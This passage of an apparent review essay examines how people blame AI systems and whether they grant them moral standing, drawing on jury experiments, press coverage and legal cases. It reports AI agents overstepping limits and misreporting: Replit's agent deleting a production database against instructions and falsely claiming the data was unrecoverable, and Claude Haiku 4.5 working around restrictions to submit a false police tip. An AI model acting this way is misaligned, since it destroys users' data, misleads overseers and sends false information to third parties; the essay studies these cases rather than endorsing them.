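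The accountant whose chatbot cited a nonexistent court ruling could go through these steps. The chatbot caused the error by putting the ruling in her draft. If she thinks it meant to deceive her, she will wonder why. If she thinks it was an accident, she may still feel that a program sold for office work can and should check its citations. But she can ask the same questions about her own role, since she could have looked up the ruling in five minutes.

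A person needs to see some agency in a thing to blame it in this way, but she doesn't need to believe that it can suffer or has interests that count. Stafford (2015) points out in *Persuasive blame and third party blame* that blame in this model always targets an agent, never an object. A driver who blames her brakes is therefore only saying what caused the accident, while someone who says that a chatbot should have known better is, at least for the moment, treating it as a moral agent.

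Blaming software may also be easier than blaming people. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes blame as public criticism that can harm everyone involved, so communities expect the critic to have evidence. A colleague blamed for a mistake may object or hold a grudge, but few people worry about being unfair to a chatbot.

### Four cases for a mock jury

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific. They taught them a simplified legal idea of fault, in which an act counts only if a careful party would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and the harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, all involving a victim who had lost $100,000, a user, a company and the company's AI system, GenAIZ:

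- A fan of an influencer made fake recordings of her pleading for help, one of them with GenAIZ. A scammer played one to her husband, who paid a ransom.
- A man with a kidney condition followed a GenAIZ diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, ignoring the plan's warning to see a doctor. The fasting put him in hospital.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to GenAIZ, which later reproduced long excerpts for strangers. The author lost his book deal.
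- A restaurant owner asked GenAIZ to fix his slow website, and it deleted his neighbour's business records from the server they shared.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 percent) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one. Participants faulted the AI much more often when GenAIZ itself had done the harmful thing. It received some fault in 40 percent of answers about the leaked novel and 37 percent about the deleted records, but only 16 percent about the kidnapping scam and 10 percent about the diet. In the scam, nobody could show that the scammer had used the GenAIZ recording, and the diet itself was safe. This pattern fits the path model, in which people blame an agent only if they think it caused the harm.

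Some of these jurors clearly blamed the AI system, beyond naming it as a cause. One gave GenAIZ 65 percent of the fault for the deleted records because it hadn't checked with anyone first, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35 percent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. But the form listed the AI system as one of four parties, and some people may have given it a share of the fault mainly because it was listed.

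At the end, participants rated the agency and experience of the AI systems they use in daily life. These ratings were barely related to how much fault they had assigned to GenAIZ (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero). Two thirds gave the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure, so many of the jurors who blamed the AI presumably also thought that AI feels nothing. This is good evidence that blame does not depend on a general tendency to see minds in machines. It doesn't rule out that the jurors saw agency in GenAIZ when it deleted the files, because Nguyen and colleagues asked about other systems, and their short measure of agency was not very reliable.

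They also used the jurors' answers to test the path model on the three human and corporate parties. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more obligation or capacity to prevent it usually received at least as much fault (84 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent if the shares had been shuffled). But parties with identical answers received shares within 10 points of each other only 37 percent of the time. The model seems much better at predicting who gets more blame than how much. The jurors did not answer these questions about the AI system, so we can't tell whether they judged it in the same way.

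### Where does the AI's share go?

In the second round, Nguyen and colleagues told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and had them divide the fault again among the other three parties. Three jurors in the leaked-novel case had first divided the fault identically, with 15 percent for the AI, but their second divisions differed.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
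| All three jurors, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company that deployed it. Juror B divided the AI's share among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. Those shares totaled 85 percent, so dividing each by 0.85 brings the total to 100 (10 becomes 11.8, 40 becomes 47.1 and 35 becomes 41.2). Juror C raised the victim's share by 15 points and the user's by 10, and lowered the company's.

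If the law reduces the author's damages by his share of the fault, he could recover at most $90,000 from a jury of people like A, $88,000 from one like B and $75,000 from one like C. Nguyen and colleagues call this shift of blame from the AI to the victim or the user "blame leakage".

How common it is depends on what we think should have happened. Suppose the company ought to absorb everything, as juror A thought. Then both B and C leaked blame, as did 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, or 73 percent. Suppose instead that the AI's share should simply disappear and leave the others in proportion. Then B did nothing unusual and only C leaked blame, as did 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent. (The second calculation leaves out two answers that had given the AI all of the fault.)

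Both standards have some legal support. Employers are generally liable for the faults of their employees, and manufacturers are sometimes liable for defective products even if they were careful. Courts could treat a company that deploys an AI system like an employer or a manufacturer, which would support the 73 percent figure. But when a party at fault is bankrupt, American law usually divides its share among the others in proportion, which supports the 27 percent figure.

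The lower figure is better evidence that people actively move blame toward users and victims, because simple rescaling can't explain it. But it probably includes some jurors who just changed their minds about the case. They could see their earlier answers, so they hadn't forgotten them, but having to give new figures could have prompted them to reconsider.

In the last round, Nguyen and colleagues told jurors how fault would affect compensation. Two thirds of the jurors learned a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as one under which a victim with half of the fault gets nothing. Only 10 of their 258 answers moved across the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who learned gradual rules. Jurors who crossed it tended to give new arguments about the facts without mentioning the money. One lowered a victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough for him to be paid, and gave the same reasons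 as before. The reasons people give for blaming someone may therefore not always be their actual reasons.

### Blaming the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a pattern in which a person with little control over an automated machine takes the blame for an accident when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish named the pattern after a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

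One of her examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The first headlines named the car. After video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash, coverage turned to her. The local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

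Sometimes certification rules leave only a human to blame. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had failed to recover from a stall. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. This one had met that standard, so under the rules only the pilots could have failed.

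Elish doesn't think this always happens. In the 1980s, software errors in a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and a New York Times headline blamed a computer mistake. The technicians could not have known the machine was malfunctioning, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer.

Her cases show how a crumple zone can form, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. Experiments have given mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed a human driver more than an automated car when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Measured against the standard that the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, their own jurors moved some of it to the user in 48 answers and to the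 victim in 40. The victim is therefore at risk of being blamed as well as the nearest human, but the idea of a crumple zone covers only the latter.

### Less outrage at algorithms

People may also be less angry when a machine does something wrong than when a person does. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because female applicants had received low ratings. Some participants read that a human resources specialist gave the ratings, and others read that an algorithm did. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm.

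The participants also thought that the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than the human (59 against 75), and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. To test this explanation more directly, the researchers varied which company had written the algorithm. People were about as outraged at an algorithm from a company known for treating women badly (5.83 on a seven-point scale) as at a prejudiced human (5.85). Outrage fell to 4.96 when the company was known for treating women well, although the algorithm had done the same thing.

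This explanation matches the path model, which makes intention and reasons central to blame. Among Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap, so the gap was not due to ignorance of the technology.

The effect is modest, and 61 out of 100 is still a good deal of outrage. In the main study, the difference was not statistically significant in the first 240 people, so Bigman and colleagues recruited more. They disclosed this and found the effect in five further studies, so it is probably real.

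Results for the company that used the algorithm were less consistent. In one study, people were about equally outraged at the company whether a human or an algorithm had discriminated. In another, they judged the company slightly less harshly when it used an algorithm and were less likely to hold it legally liable. Using an algorithm may therefore reduce the blame a company receives, even when people place little blame on the algorithm itself.

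### When is each pattern likely?

These studies measured different things (shares of fault, press coverage and anger), so one accident could produce all of the patterns. For example, if a hospital's software sent a patient home too early, a jury might assign the software some fault while newspapers concentrated on the nurse who signed the form.

People seem most likely to blame the system itself when it carried out the harmful act and they have the option of naming it. They are more likely to blame the nearest human when that person had a formal duty to watch the machine, the accident was sudden and public, and nobody has yet examined the software. People should be less outraged when a system does wrong than when a person does, and this gap should be largest for wrongs that depend on a motive, such as discrimination. It may be smaller for accidents such as a deleted file, where the loss is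 the same whatever the motive, but Bigman and colleagues did not test this. Once people have to name someone who can pay, they stop naming the system and argue about who should take on its share of the blame.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline did not give the discount after travel. When Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy.

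In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal who decided the case, wrote that "in effect" this suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Many people think Air Canada made that claim itself, but it was the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's argument. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) also describes it that way.

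Nothing in the decision suggests that anyone at Air Canada believed the chatbot had a mind. The airline grouped it with employees because that suited its defence. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site, which would have shifted the blame to Moffatt. Rivers rejected both arguments because the chatbot was just part of the website, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

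The full headline of CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* attributes the mistake to the chatbot but adds that the airline has to pay for it. In the legal press, Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* (2024) focuses on the airline's denial and mentions the chatbot only at the end of the full headline, as the source of the misinformation.

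### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, a company whose software writes programs from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted a database with records on more than 1,200 executives. When he questioned it, it produced an apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part" and an explanation that it had panicked, according to Fortune (2025).

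Lemkin wrote that Replit "goes rogue", but also that he understood it was "a tool, with flaws like every tool". He later told Fortune that all AIs "lie", and that this is "as much a feature as a bug". Like the accountant, he used the language of blame for something he called a tool, and he gave no sign of thinking he owed it anything.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also made the agent the subject of his sentence when he wrote that it had "deleted data from the production database". But he called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and announced new safeguards. SFist (2025) reports that he also offered Lemkin a refund.

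Many headlines repeated the agent's own account. In SFist's the agent panicked, and in Fortune's it wiped out a database and then apologised. The agent's output was unreliable, though. It had also included a claim that Lemkin could not recover the data, which he then did. The Stack (2025) instead attributed the deletion to Lemkin, reporting that a chief executive had "managed to delete" the database. It suggested that he should have read the manual, which explained how to undo such changes. This looks like a crumple zone, except that Lemkin had chosen the tool himself and was also the person it harmed.

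### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was taking part in an automated exercise that involved making up and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip began "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing someone near the scene. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later.

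Anthropic's report presented Claude as the actor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the report described most of the incidents it covered as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That word suggests a character trait. But the report also disclosed a gap in Anthropic's own instructions, which told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive but did not rule out filling in forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes this admission and the company's view that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

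Most headlines said the model took the action and included the company's name. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) has the model submitting the tip and the company facing criticism. In the statement it quotes, the police blamed the company, not Claude. They said that "the company must strengthen its safeguards" and that the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, for which only Anthropic could have been responsible, was unacceptable.

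### Who acted and who answered for it

Air Canada, Masad and Anthropic all described their systems as the source of the error, but Air Canada was denying liability, while Masad and Anthropic were promising repairs. We therefore can't tell from this wording whether a company is trying to avoid blame.

A system's name may also affect who is blamed. When Lemkin complained that "Replit" had gone rogue, the name could have meant the agent, the product or the company. Claude has its own name, so a headline writer can blame it separately from Anthropic. Air Canada's chatbot had no name and appears in the coverage as the airline's property. Nobody seems to have tested whether giving a system its own name draws blame away from its maker, though this would be easy to do with invented news stories. The closest evidence is that some managers shifted accountability toward an "AI employee" with a name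 and a job title.

The people affected all complained to the company. They may have done so even if they saw agency in the system, because Moffatt wanted a refund, Lemkin wanted his data to be safe and the police wanted better safeguards, and only a company could provide these. They were in much the same position as the mock jurors in the second round, who could no longer choose the AI.

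## Does admiring an AI system's competence lead people to grant it standing?

People can admire what an AI system does without thinking that anyone owes it anything. A chess player may study a program's games for years, call its play beautiful, and then delete it to free up space. As far as researchers can tell, this attitude is fairly typical. Impressive ability makes people expect more from a system, and sometimes fear it more, but does little by itself to make them grant it standing.

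One possible explanation is that competence lowers standing, because people who see something as a capable doer find it harder to imagine it suffering. Another is that competence adds very little, because people's concern depends mostly on other things, such as whether they think the system can feel. If two systems differ only in how well they do their jobs, people should care less about the better one under the first explanation, and care about both roughly equally under the second.

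### Doers and sufferers

Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, made the best-known argument for a trade-off between moral agency (the capacity to do good or harm) and moral patiency (the capacity to be helped or harmed). They think people picture morality as involving two parties, such as a thief and his victim or a rescuer and the person she saves. Once people have put someone in one of these roles, they find it hard to see him in the other, much as audiences typecast actors. Someone with a lot of moral agency should therefore seem to have less moral patiency.

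In one study, participants imagined 14 people stepping barefoot on a piece of glass, including Hitler, Mother Teresa, an orphan and a network administrator. The more praise or blame participants thought someone deserved, the less pain they expected that person to feel (a correlation of −0.67). In another study, participants divided tablets between pairs of people. The tablets cause a few minutes of pain, and participants gave more of them to Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama than to a schoolteacher and a radiology technician. One participant reasoned that the Dalai Lama could cope with the pain after everything he had achieved.

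*The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that people attributed less moral patiency to an assistant that had acted immorally than to one that had done something neutral, whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. The drop was smaller for the chatbot, perhaps because people already attribute so little to chatbots.

However, doing wrong is different from being good at a job, and Gray and Wegner's results suggest that only moral agency makes someone seem less sensitive. Some participants read that a man called Jeffrey had persuaded his companion Michael to leave a restaurant without paying, while others read that he had persuaded Michael to book particular flights for a business trip. Both groups thought Jeffrey had acted more intentionally than Michael. In both stories, the men then tripped and scraped their hands, and participants judged who felt more pain on a scale from 1 (definitely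 Michael) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey). The average was 3.47 after the restaurant story, so people thought Jeffrey felt slightly less pain, but 4.09 after the flight story, almost exactly the midpoint.

Another study compared a chief executive who had worked his way up from the mail room with a nursing home employee who secretly enjoyed hurting people. Participants considered the executive more powerful, determined and dominant, but also thought a murderer was more likely to kill him. The murder question is an odd measure of moral patiency, since participants may have assumed that a psychopath can defend himself. Still, neither study provides evidence that ordinary competence makes people seem less able to suffer.

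If this is right, typecasting gives no reason to expect that a chess program's skill will lower its standing. Typecasting matters more for systems whose work people judge as morally right or wrong, such as self-driving cars or software that decides which patients to treat first.

*Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) argues that typecasting defines morality too narrowly, as involving just two parties, and questions the data. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* reports six studies that found nearly the opposite of what typecasting predicts, with people attributing less agency to those who had done harm. This lower perceived agency statistically accounted for the lower moral standing people gave them, which suggests that agency supports standing.

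Replications haven't settled the dispute. FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in a public database of replication studies, lists one successful replication. In that study, people held an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult. This result is unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether doing good or harm makes someone seem less sensitive to pain.

### Competent but cold

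Another theory explains how people can respect a thing's abilities without wanting to protect it. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske (2006) argues that people judge each other mainly on warmth (intentions, including friendliness and trustworthiness) and competence (ability, including intelligence and skill). According to the stereotype content model, which Fiske helped to develop, people tend to envy groups they see as competent but cold, such as the rich. They may cooperate with such groups when it is useful, but they feel little urge to help them. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) summarises research in which competent but cold individuals are treated with caution or excluded.

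In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) applied the model to AI in nine studies with 3,300 people. Participants saw systems as more competent when they operated independently of human direction, and as warmer when they pursued interests that matched people's own. Both judgments helped predict whether people would cooperate with an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. An AI system can therefore seem more competent without seeming warmer, and may even seem more of a rival.

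In one small study, 30 people expected to be more polite to AI systems than to ordinary tools with similar uses, but no more grateful. Gratitude is closer to standing than politeness is, because it recognises a contribution. However, a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference in gratitude.

It isn't clear that people see today's chatbots as cold. *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated language models about as warm as other humans and more competent. In *The silicon service spectrum*, moderately competent chatbots seemed warmer than either the most or the least competent ones. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred AI agents that seemed less competent. *Beyond the Machine* proposes that great competence becomes threatening mainly when a system acts on its own, which would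 explain why people can enjoy a highly capable chess program but worry about a highly capable hiring program.

Even when people see an AI system as competent but cold, the stereotype content model predicts how they will treat it better than it predicts whether they think they can wrong it. People who envy the rich as competent but cold still believe that the rich can feel pain, own property and sue.

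The psychologist Nick Haslam's theory of dehumanisation bears more directly on standing. In a 2006 review, he distinguished two ways people deny others full humanity. They can liken others to animals, denying them reason, refinement and self-control, or to machines, denying them emotion, warmth and individuality. A hospital manager who thinks of her surgeons as machines may greatly respect their skill, yet not consider that they get tired or upset.

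Haslam's account shows that people can respect someone's ability while being indifferent to their feelings. It doesn't imply that greater ability causes greater indifference, and he thinks agency is among the qualities people deny when they liken someone to a machine. He also describes people denying other humans qualities they would normally grant them, whereas most people attribute very little feeling to AI systems to begin with.

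### An assistant called Corion

The four experiments by Pauketat and colleagues come closest to testing for a trade-off in AI. The researchers invented an assistant called Corion, which does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. They kept its skills the same in every version but varied whether it was autonomous and whether it was sentient.

When Corion was described as autonomous, it turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its calculations and chose to read about wind and heat instead. When it was described as sentient, it felt intense pleasure at the cool air and stayed content for a long time. Without autonomy, Corion could not turn itself on, and without sentience, it felt nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and told it to work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

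The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The other two varied both, using all four combinations. Participants rated Corion's mind and then answered questions about AI in general, such as whether AI systems deserve respect, whether fairness applies to them, and whether they may harm people.

The table shows how much each description changed the answers, measured as Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The figures for experiments 3 and 4 were converted from the published test statistics.

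| Experiment | Trait described | AI deserves good treatment | Fairness applies to AI | AI may harm people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | Autonomy | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 2 (256 people) | Sentience | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 3 (741 people) | Autonomy | 0.22 | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.24 |
| 3 | Sentience | 0.41 | 0.26 | No clear effect |
| 4 (1,451 people) | Autonomy | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
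| 4 | Sentience | 0.28 | 0.24 | No clear effect |

Autonomy raised both measures of moral consideration in every experiment that varied it, although one of the increases was not statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off, in which autonomy would lower both measures. Combining autonomy with sentience did not clearly lower moral consideration either. In the third experiment, people who read that Corion was both autonomous and sentient thought AI deserved about as good treatment as those who read that it was only sentient. In the fourth, only the people who read about a Corion with neither trait stood out, and they showed the least moral consideration.

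Sentience mattered more than autonomy in the last two experiments, but not by much in the largest one. Autonomy had the bigger effect in a comparison of the first two, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers recruited the two groups separately. Pauketat and colleagues combined 42 effects from all four experiments and found an average of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. Those averages include the much larger effects on how much mind people saw in Corion, so they are a poor measure of the effects on moral consideration in particular.

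Describing AI as autonomous made it seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy. Describing it as sentient did so only in the second experiment, where the description did not specify whether Corion was autonomous and participants may have assumed that a machine with feelings would also act on its own. However, describing Corion as autonomous never made people significantly more likely to favour bans on advanced AI.

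Autonomy may increase moral consideration because people treat it as a sign of feeling. In the first experiment, which did not say whether Corion could feel, people who read about the autonomous version rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale. Exploratory analyses also suggest that perceived sentience helps to explain the rise in moral consideration. In Gray and Wegner's supercomputer experiment, by contrast, people did not attribute more feeling to a computer that could plan and act independently. But besides planning well, the autonomous Corion lost interest in its work and became curious about the weather, which many people would take as a hint of an inner life.

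We can't learn the effect of admiration from these experiments because Corion was equally skilled in every version. A system can be autonomous without being especially good at anything, like a robot vacuum cleaner, or brilliant without choosing its own goals, like a chess program. To test the effect of competence, researchers have to vary how well the system performs.

### Does better work earn more concern?

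Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, varied how competent an AI system appeared. They told 374 people in Britain about OmegaAI, an imaginary system meant to help develop vaccines. Some read that independent experts had tested it and found that it identified a promising vaccine in minutes. Others read that its answers made almost no biological sense.

People who read about the successful version expected it to be more moral (3.65 against 2.72 on a seven-point scale) and trusted it more (4.63 against 3.10). They still thought it would be less moral than an average human. In a similar experiment about the future of AI in general, people who read that it would surpass human intelligence also expected it to be more moral, but thought it more dangerous. Presumably, people find it more reassuring for an AI to save lives with a vaccine than to surpass human intelligence.

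The researchers defined "moral" as supporting the values that humans agree are important, so these ratings describe how people expect an AI system to treat them, not how they think they should treat it. If typecasting applies to AI, a system that seems unusually good might even seem less vulnerable. The OmegaAI experiment could test this by also asking whether anyone could wrong the system.

*On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) examines a version of this question for AI systems that make art. Some philosophers argue that a thing's moral standing comes from how people relate to it, or how much they value it, rather than from what it is like inside. On this view, people who value a system's paintings might come to see the system itself as mattering morally.

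Lima and colleagues found no sign that admiring an AI system's competence leads people to grant it moral standing. In one study, 140 people viewed AI-generated images. In another, with 263 people, the researchers overvalued or undervalued the images. There was no significant effect on the system's moral standing in either study. People shown the overvalued images saw slightly less agency in the system than some of the comparison groups did. Samples of this size could miss a small effect, and participants only looked at a few pictures, but the results are consistent with admiration adding little.

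Further evidence comes from the 14 AI systems in the survey by Ladak and colleagues. When participants rated one system 10 points higher than another on agency but the same on experience, they tended to rate it about 2 points higher on moral patiency. A 10-point difference in experience went with a difference of about 4 points in moral patiency. These are correlations, but a trade-off between agency and moral patiency would show the opposite pattern. The link between agency and moral patiency was somewhat stronger for AI systems than for the other things in the survey.

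Cicero and AlphaZero, the game-playing programs rated highest on agency, were rated lower on moral patiency than all three chatbots. Jennie the robot puppy had the lowest agency rating but the highest moral patiency rating of the 14 systems, at 36 out of 100. The four systems rated highest on moral patiency all had bodies, and Ladak and colleagues suggest that having a body may matter for reasons unrelated to mind. Participants also attributed high moral patiency to a river, though they thought it had almost no mind.

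All of this favours the view that competence adds little to standing over the view that competence lowers standing. A strategy program is impressive but has no face, fur or apparent feelings, and people seem to treat its ability as a fairly minor consideration when judging its standing.

### Moving the goalposts

Competence may also add little to an AI system's standing because people change their minds about what counts as an achievement. Two observations about this are called the "AI effect". The older one comes from people who worked in or wrote about the field. Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history *Machines Who Think* described how, each time a computer learned to do something such as play good checkers, critics said that this wasn't really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the same complaint when he said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

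McCorduck and Tesler thought critics were being unfair, and sometimes the critics were. But it can be reasonable to revise your opinion of a task after seeing how a machine does it. Chess looked like a test of general intelligence until programs won by searching through millions of positions a second. People who concluded that chess needs less general intelligence than they had thought were learning something about chess, even if the conclusion was convenient for human pride.

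Santoro and Monin used the same name for a change in how people think about humanity. They sorted 20 human traits into those that people think AI shares, such as logic and language, and those that seem distinctively human, such as personality and morality. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Monin works, they then had half of about 800 people read an article about the AI revolution and the other half read one about the remarkable qualities of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential to being human.

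People who reason this way will keep an AI system outside the group that matters whatever it achieves, because they will then define being human by something else. However, the study measured what people consider essential to being human, not what they think a being needs in order to deserve concern. Someone can think a sense of humour is essential to being human and still object to cruelty to dogs.

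Extreme ability may also make a machine seem less human. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when AI systems have social and emotional skills, people see a more humanlike mind in them but come to see actual humans as less human. According to PsyPost, people who saw a robot with superhuman abilities instead rated humans as more human. A machine that far exceeds human ability seems to belong to a separate category, so people contrast themselves with it. The researchers measured how people see other people, so we can only guess that this contrast lowers the machine's standing.

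The insult "clanker", which soldiers in *Star Wars* use for battle droids, became a popular online slur for robots and chatbots in 2025. Pauketat and colleagues mention it as an example of how humanlike systems may prompt people to think about AI's moral and social status. They did not test how the word affects people's attitudes, so its popularity is weak evidence that people feel contempt for AI or oppose granting it standing.

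Someone who calls a delivery robot a "clanker" may be treating it as a social inferior, which at least gives it a place in the social order, since people don't usually invent slurs for household appliances. She may also be annoyed with the company that put the robot on her pavement, or just be enjoying a joke from a film. Researchers could find out by describing the same robot with and without the word and asking whether it would be wrong to kick it.

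### Using the work without recognising the worker

Institutions have gone further than individuals in separating the value of AI systems' work from the systems' standing. Lima and colleagues note that a buyer paid more than $430,000 in 2018 for a portrait generated by an AI system. Under American law, however, an AI system can't be the author of a picture.

In the leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in an image and named a system he called the Creativity Machine as its author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal without deciding whether the machine was creative. The judges reasoned that the Copyright Act is written for human authors, because it measures the length of copyright by the author's life, lets an author's spouse and children inherit rights,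 and requires a signature to transfer ownership.

This reasoning would apply no matter how good the machine's art was. The court also left room for people to claim copyright in work they create with AI's help. Thaler wanted the Creativity Machine to be named as the author, but he wanted to own the copyright himself and did not ask for the machine to receive any money.

The public may be less firmly opposed than the courts. Lima and colleagues cite a study in which online participants were only slightly against letting an AI system hold the copyright in its own art. They also cite scholars who argue that the law should recognise AI systems as authors to protect what they create. That argument is about encouraging useful work and doesn't depend on believing that the system has interests.

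The American states of Idaho and Utah ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022 and 2024 respectively. Both laws also exclude animals, and Utah's excludes plants, land and bodies of water too. The legislators can't have thought that animals feel nothing, so these laws are poor evidence of what they think about the minds of machines. The laws do show that people can refuse one kind of standing, legal personhood, to something whose suffering they take seriously.

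There are good practical reasons to refuse legal personhood to AI. A legal person can own property, sign contracts and answer for its debts. A company might therefore create an AI "person" with no assets and let it take the blame for any harm, leaving victims with nobody worth suing. This risk is a reason to be careful about granting personhood even to a system that everyone agrees is intelligent.

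Philosophers have offered other reasons for denying AI systems standing, several of which Lima and colleagues summarise. One is that debating robots' rights distracts from more urgent problems such as privacy and fairness. Another is that human rights depend on humans having to find their own purpose, whereas machines are made for one. Joanna Bryson argues that developers should avoid creating systems that could have moral status. Someone could accept any of these reasons without underestimating what AI can do. People who profit from AI have an interest in refusing it recognition, but that doesn't make the reasons unsound.

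Mathematicians have also relied on a machine's work without treating the machine as a colleague. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving neighbouring countries the same one. Mathematicians then argued about whether to accept a proof that no person could check by hand. Those who accepted it gave the credit to Appel and Haken. They had devised the method that the computer followed, so they had a stronger claim to credit than someone who just asks an AI agent for a proof.

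Mathematicians have sensible reasons to credit only people even when an AI agent finds the proof. Credit helps mathematicians get jobs and prizes, and it lets readers know whom to ask about a step they don't understand and who is responsible for mistakes. An AI agent has no career to advance, and the company that runs it can answer readers' questions. Readers still have good reason to want to know which parts of a proof came from a machine, and mathematicians can disclose this without treating the machine as deserving thanks.

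## How does casting AI systems as servants affect how people regard them?

A company that calls its product an assistant encourages customers to expect skilled help and to give orders. For much of history, people relied on skilled servants without acknowledging them as people whose knowledge or interests counted. It is much less clear whether calling a machine a servant has a similar effect. Experiments have found that people feel less warmly towards a machine servant than a machine friend, but they can feel that way without thinking the servant has less of a mind.

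### Living tools

Aristotle wrote in *Politics* that a ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the lookout. He thought of a slave as a living instrument too, one that belonged to its owner. He added that masters would have no need of slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

Aristotle did not think that slaves lacked skill. He mentions a man in Syracuse who earned money by teaching them their duties, and says such teaching could extend to cookery. But he considered all this knowledge servile. The master needed only to know how to order what the slave had to know how to do, and a master who could afford a steward didn't even need to give the orders, which left him free for philosophy or politics. He could depend on his cook for every meal without thinking that the cook's knowledge earned any respect. (Hegel later argued that this kind of dependence undermines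 the master.)

Aristotle thought slaves had minds. He believed that people who were slaves by nature could follow reason but did not possess it, whereas animals could not even follow it. He also reported that some of his contemporaries thought slavery was unjust and existed only by law.

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *The Presentation of Self*, called the servant the classic "non-person", someone who is in the room while the hosts entertain their guests but whom everyone treats, in some ways, as absent. He quotes Frances Trollope, an English writer who visited the United States around 1830. She saw a young woman crowd the woman beside her at dinner to avoid touching a man's elbow, and saw the same young woman calmly lace her corset in front of a black footman.

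Goffman called this an extreme example. He thought a servant's presence usually restrains people a little, especially when the servant's social position is close to theirs. He also noticed that people sometimes treat their superiors as absent. On the island where he did his research, poor crofters did this to the visiting doctor because they didn't know how else to deal with him, and they presumably didn't doubt that he had a mind. Treating someone as absent is therefore a way of managing a situation, and it is weak evidence of what people think of that person's abilities.

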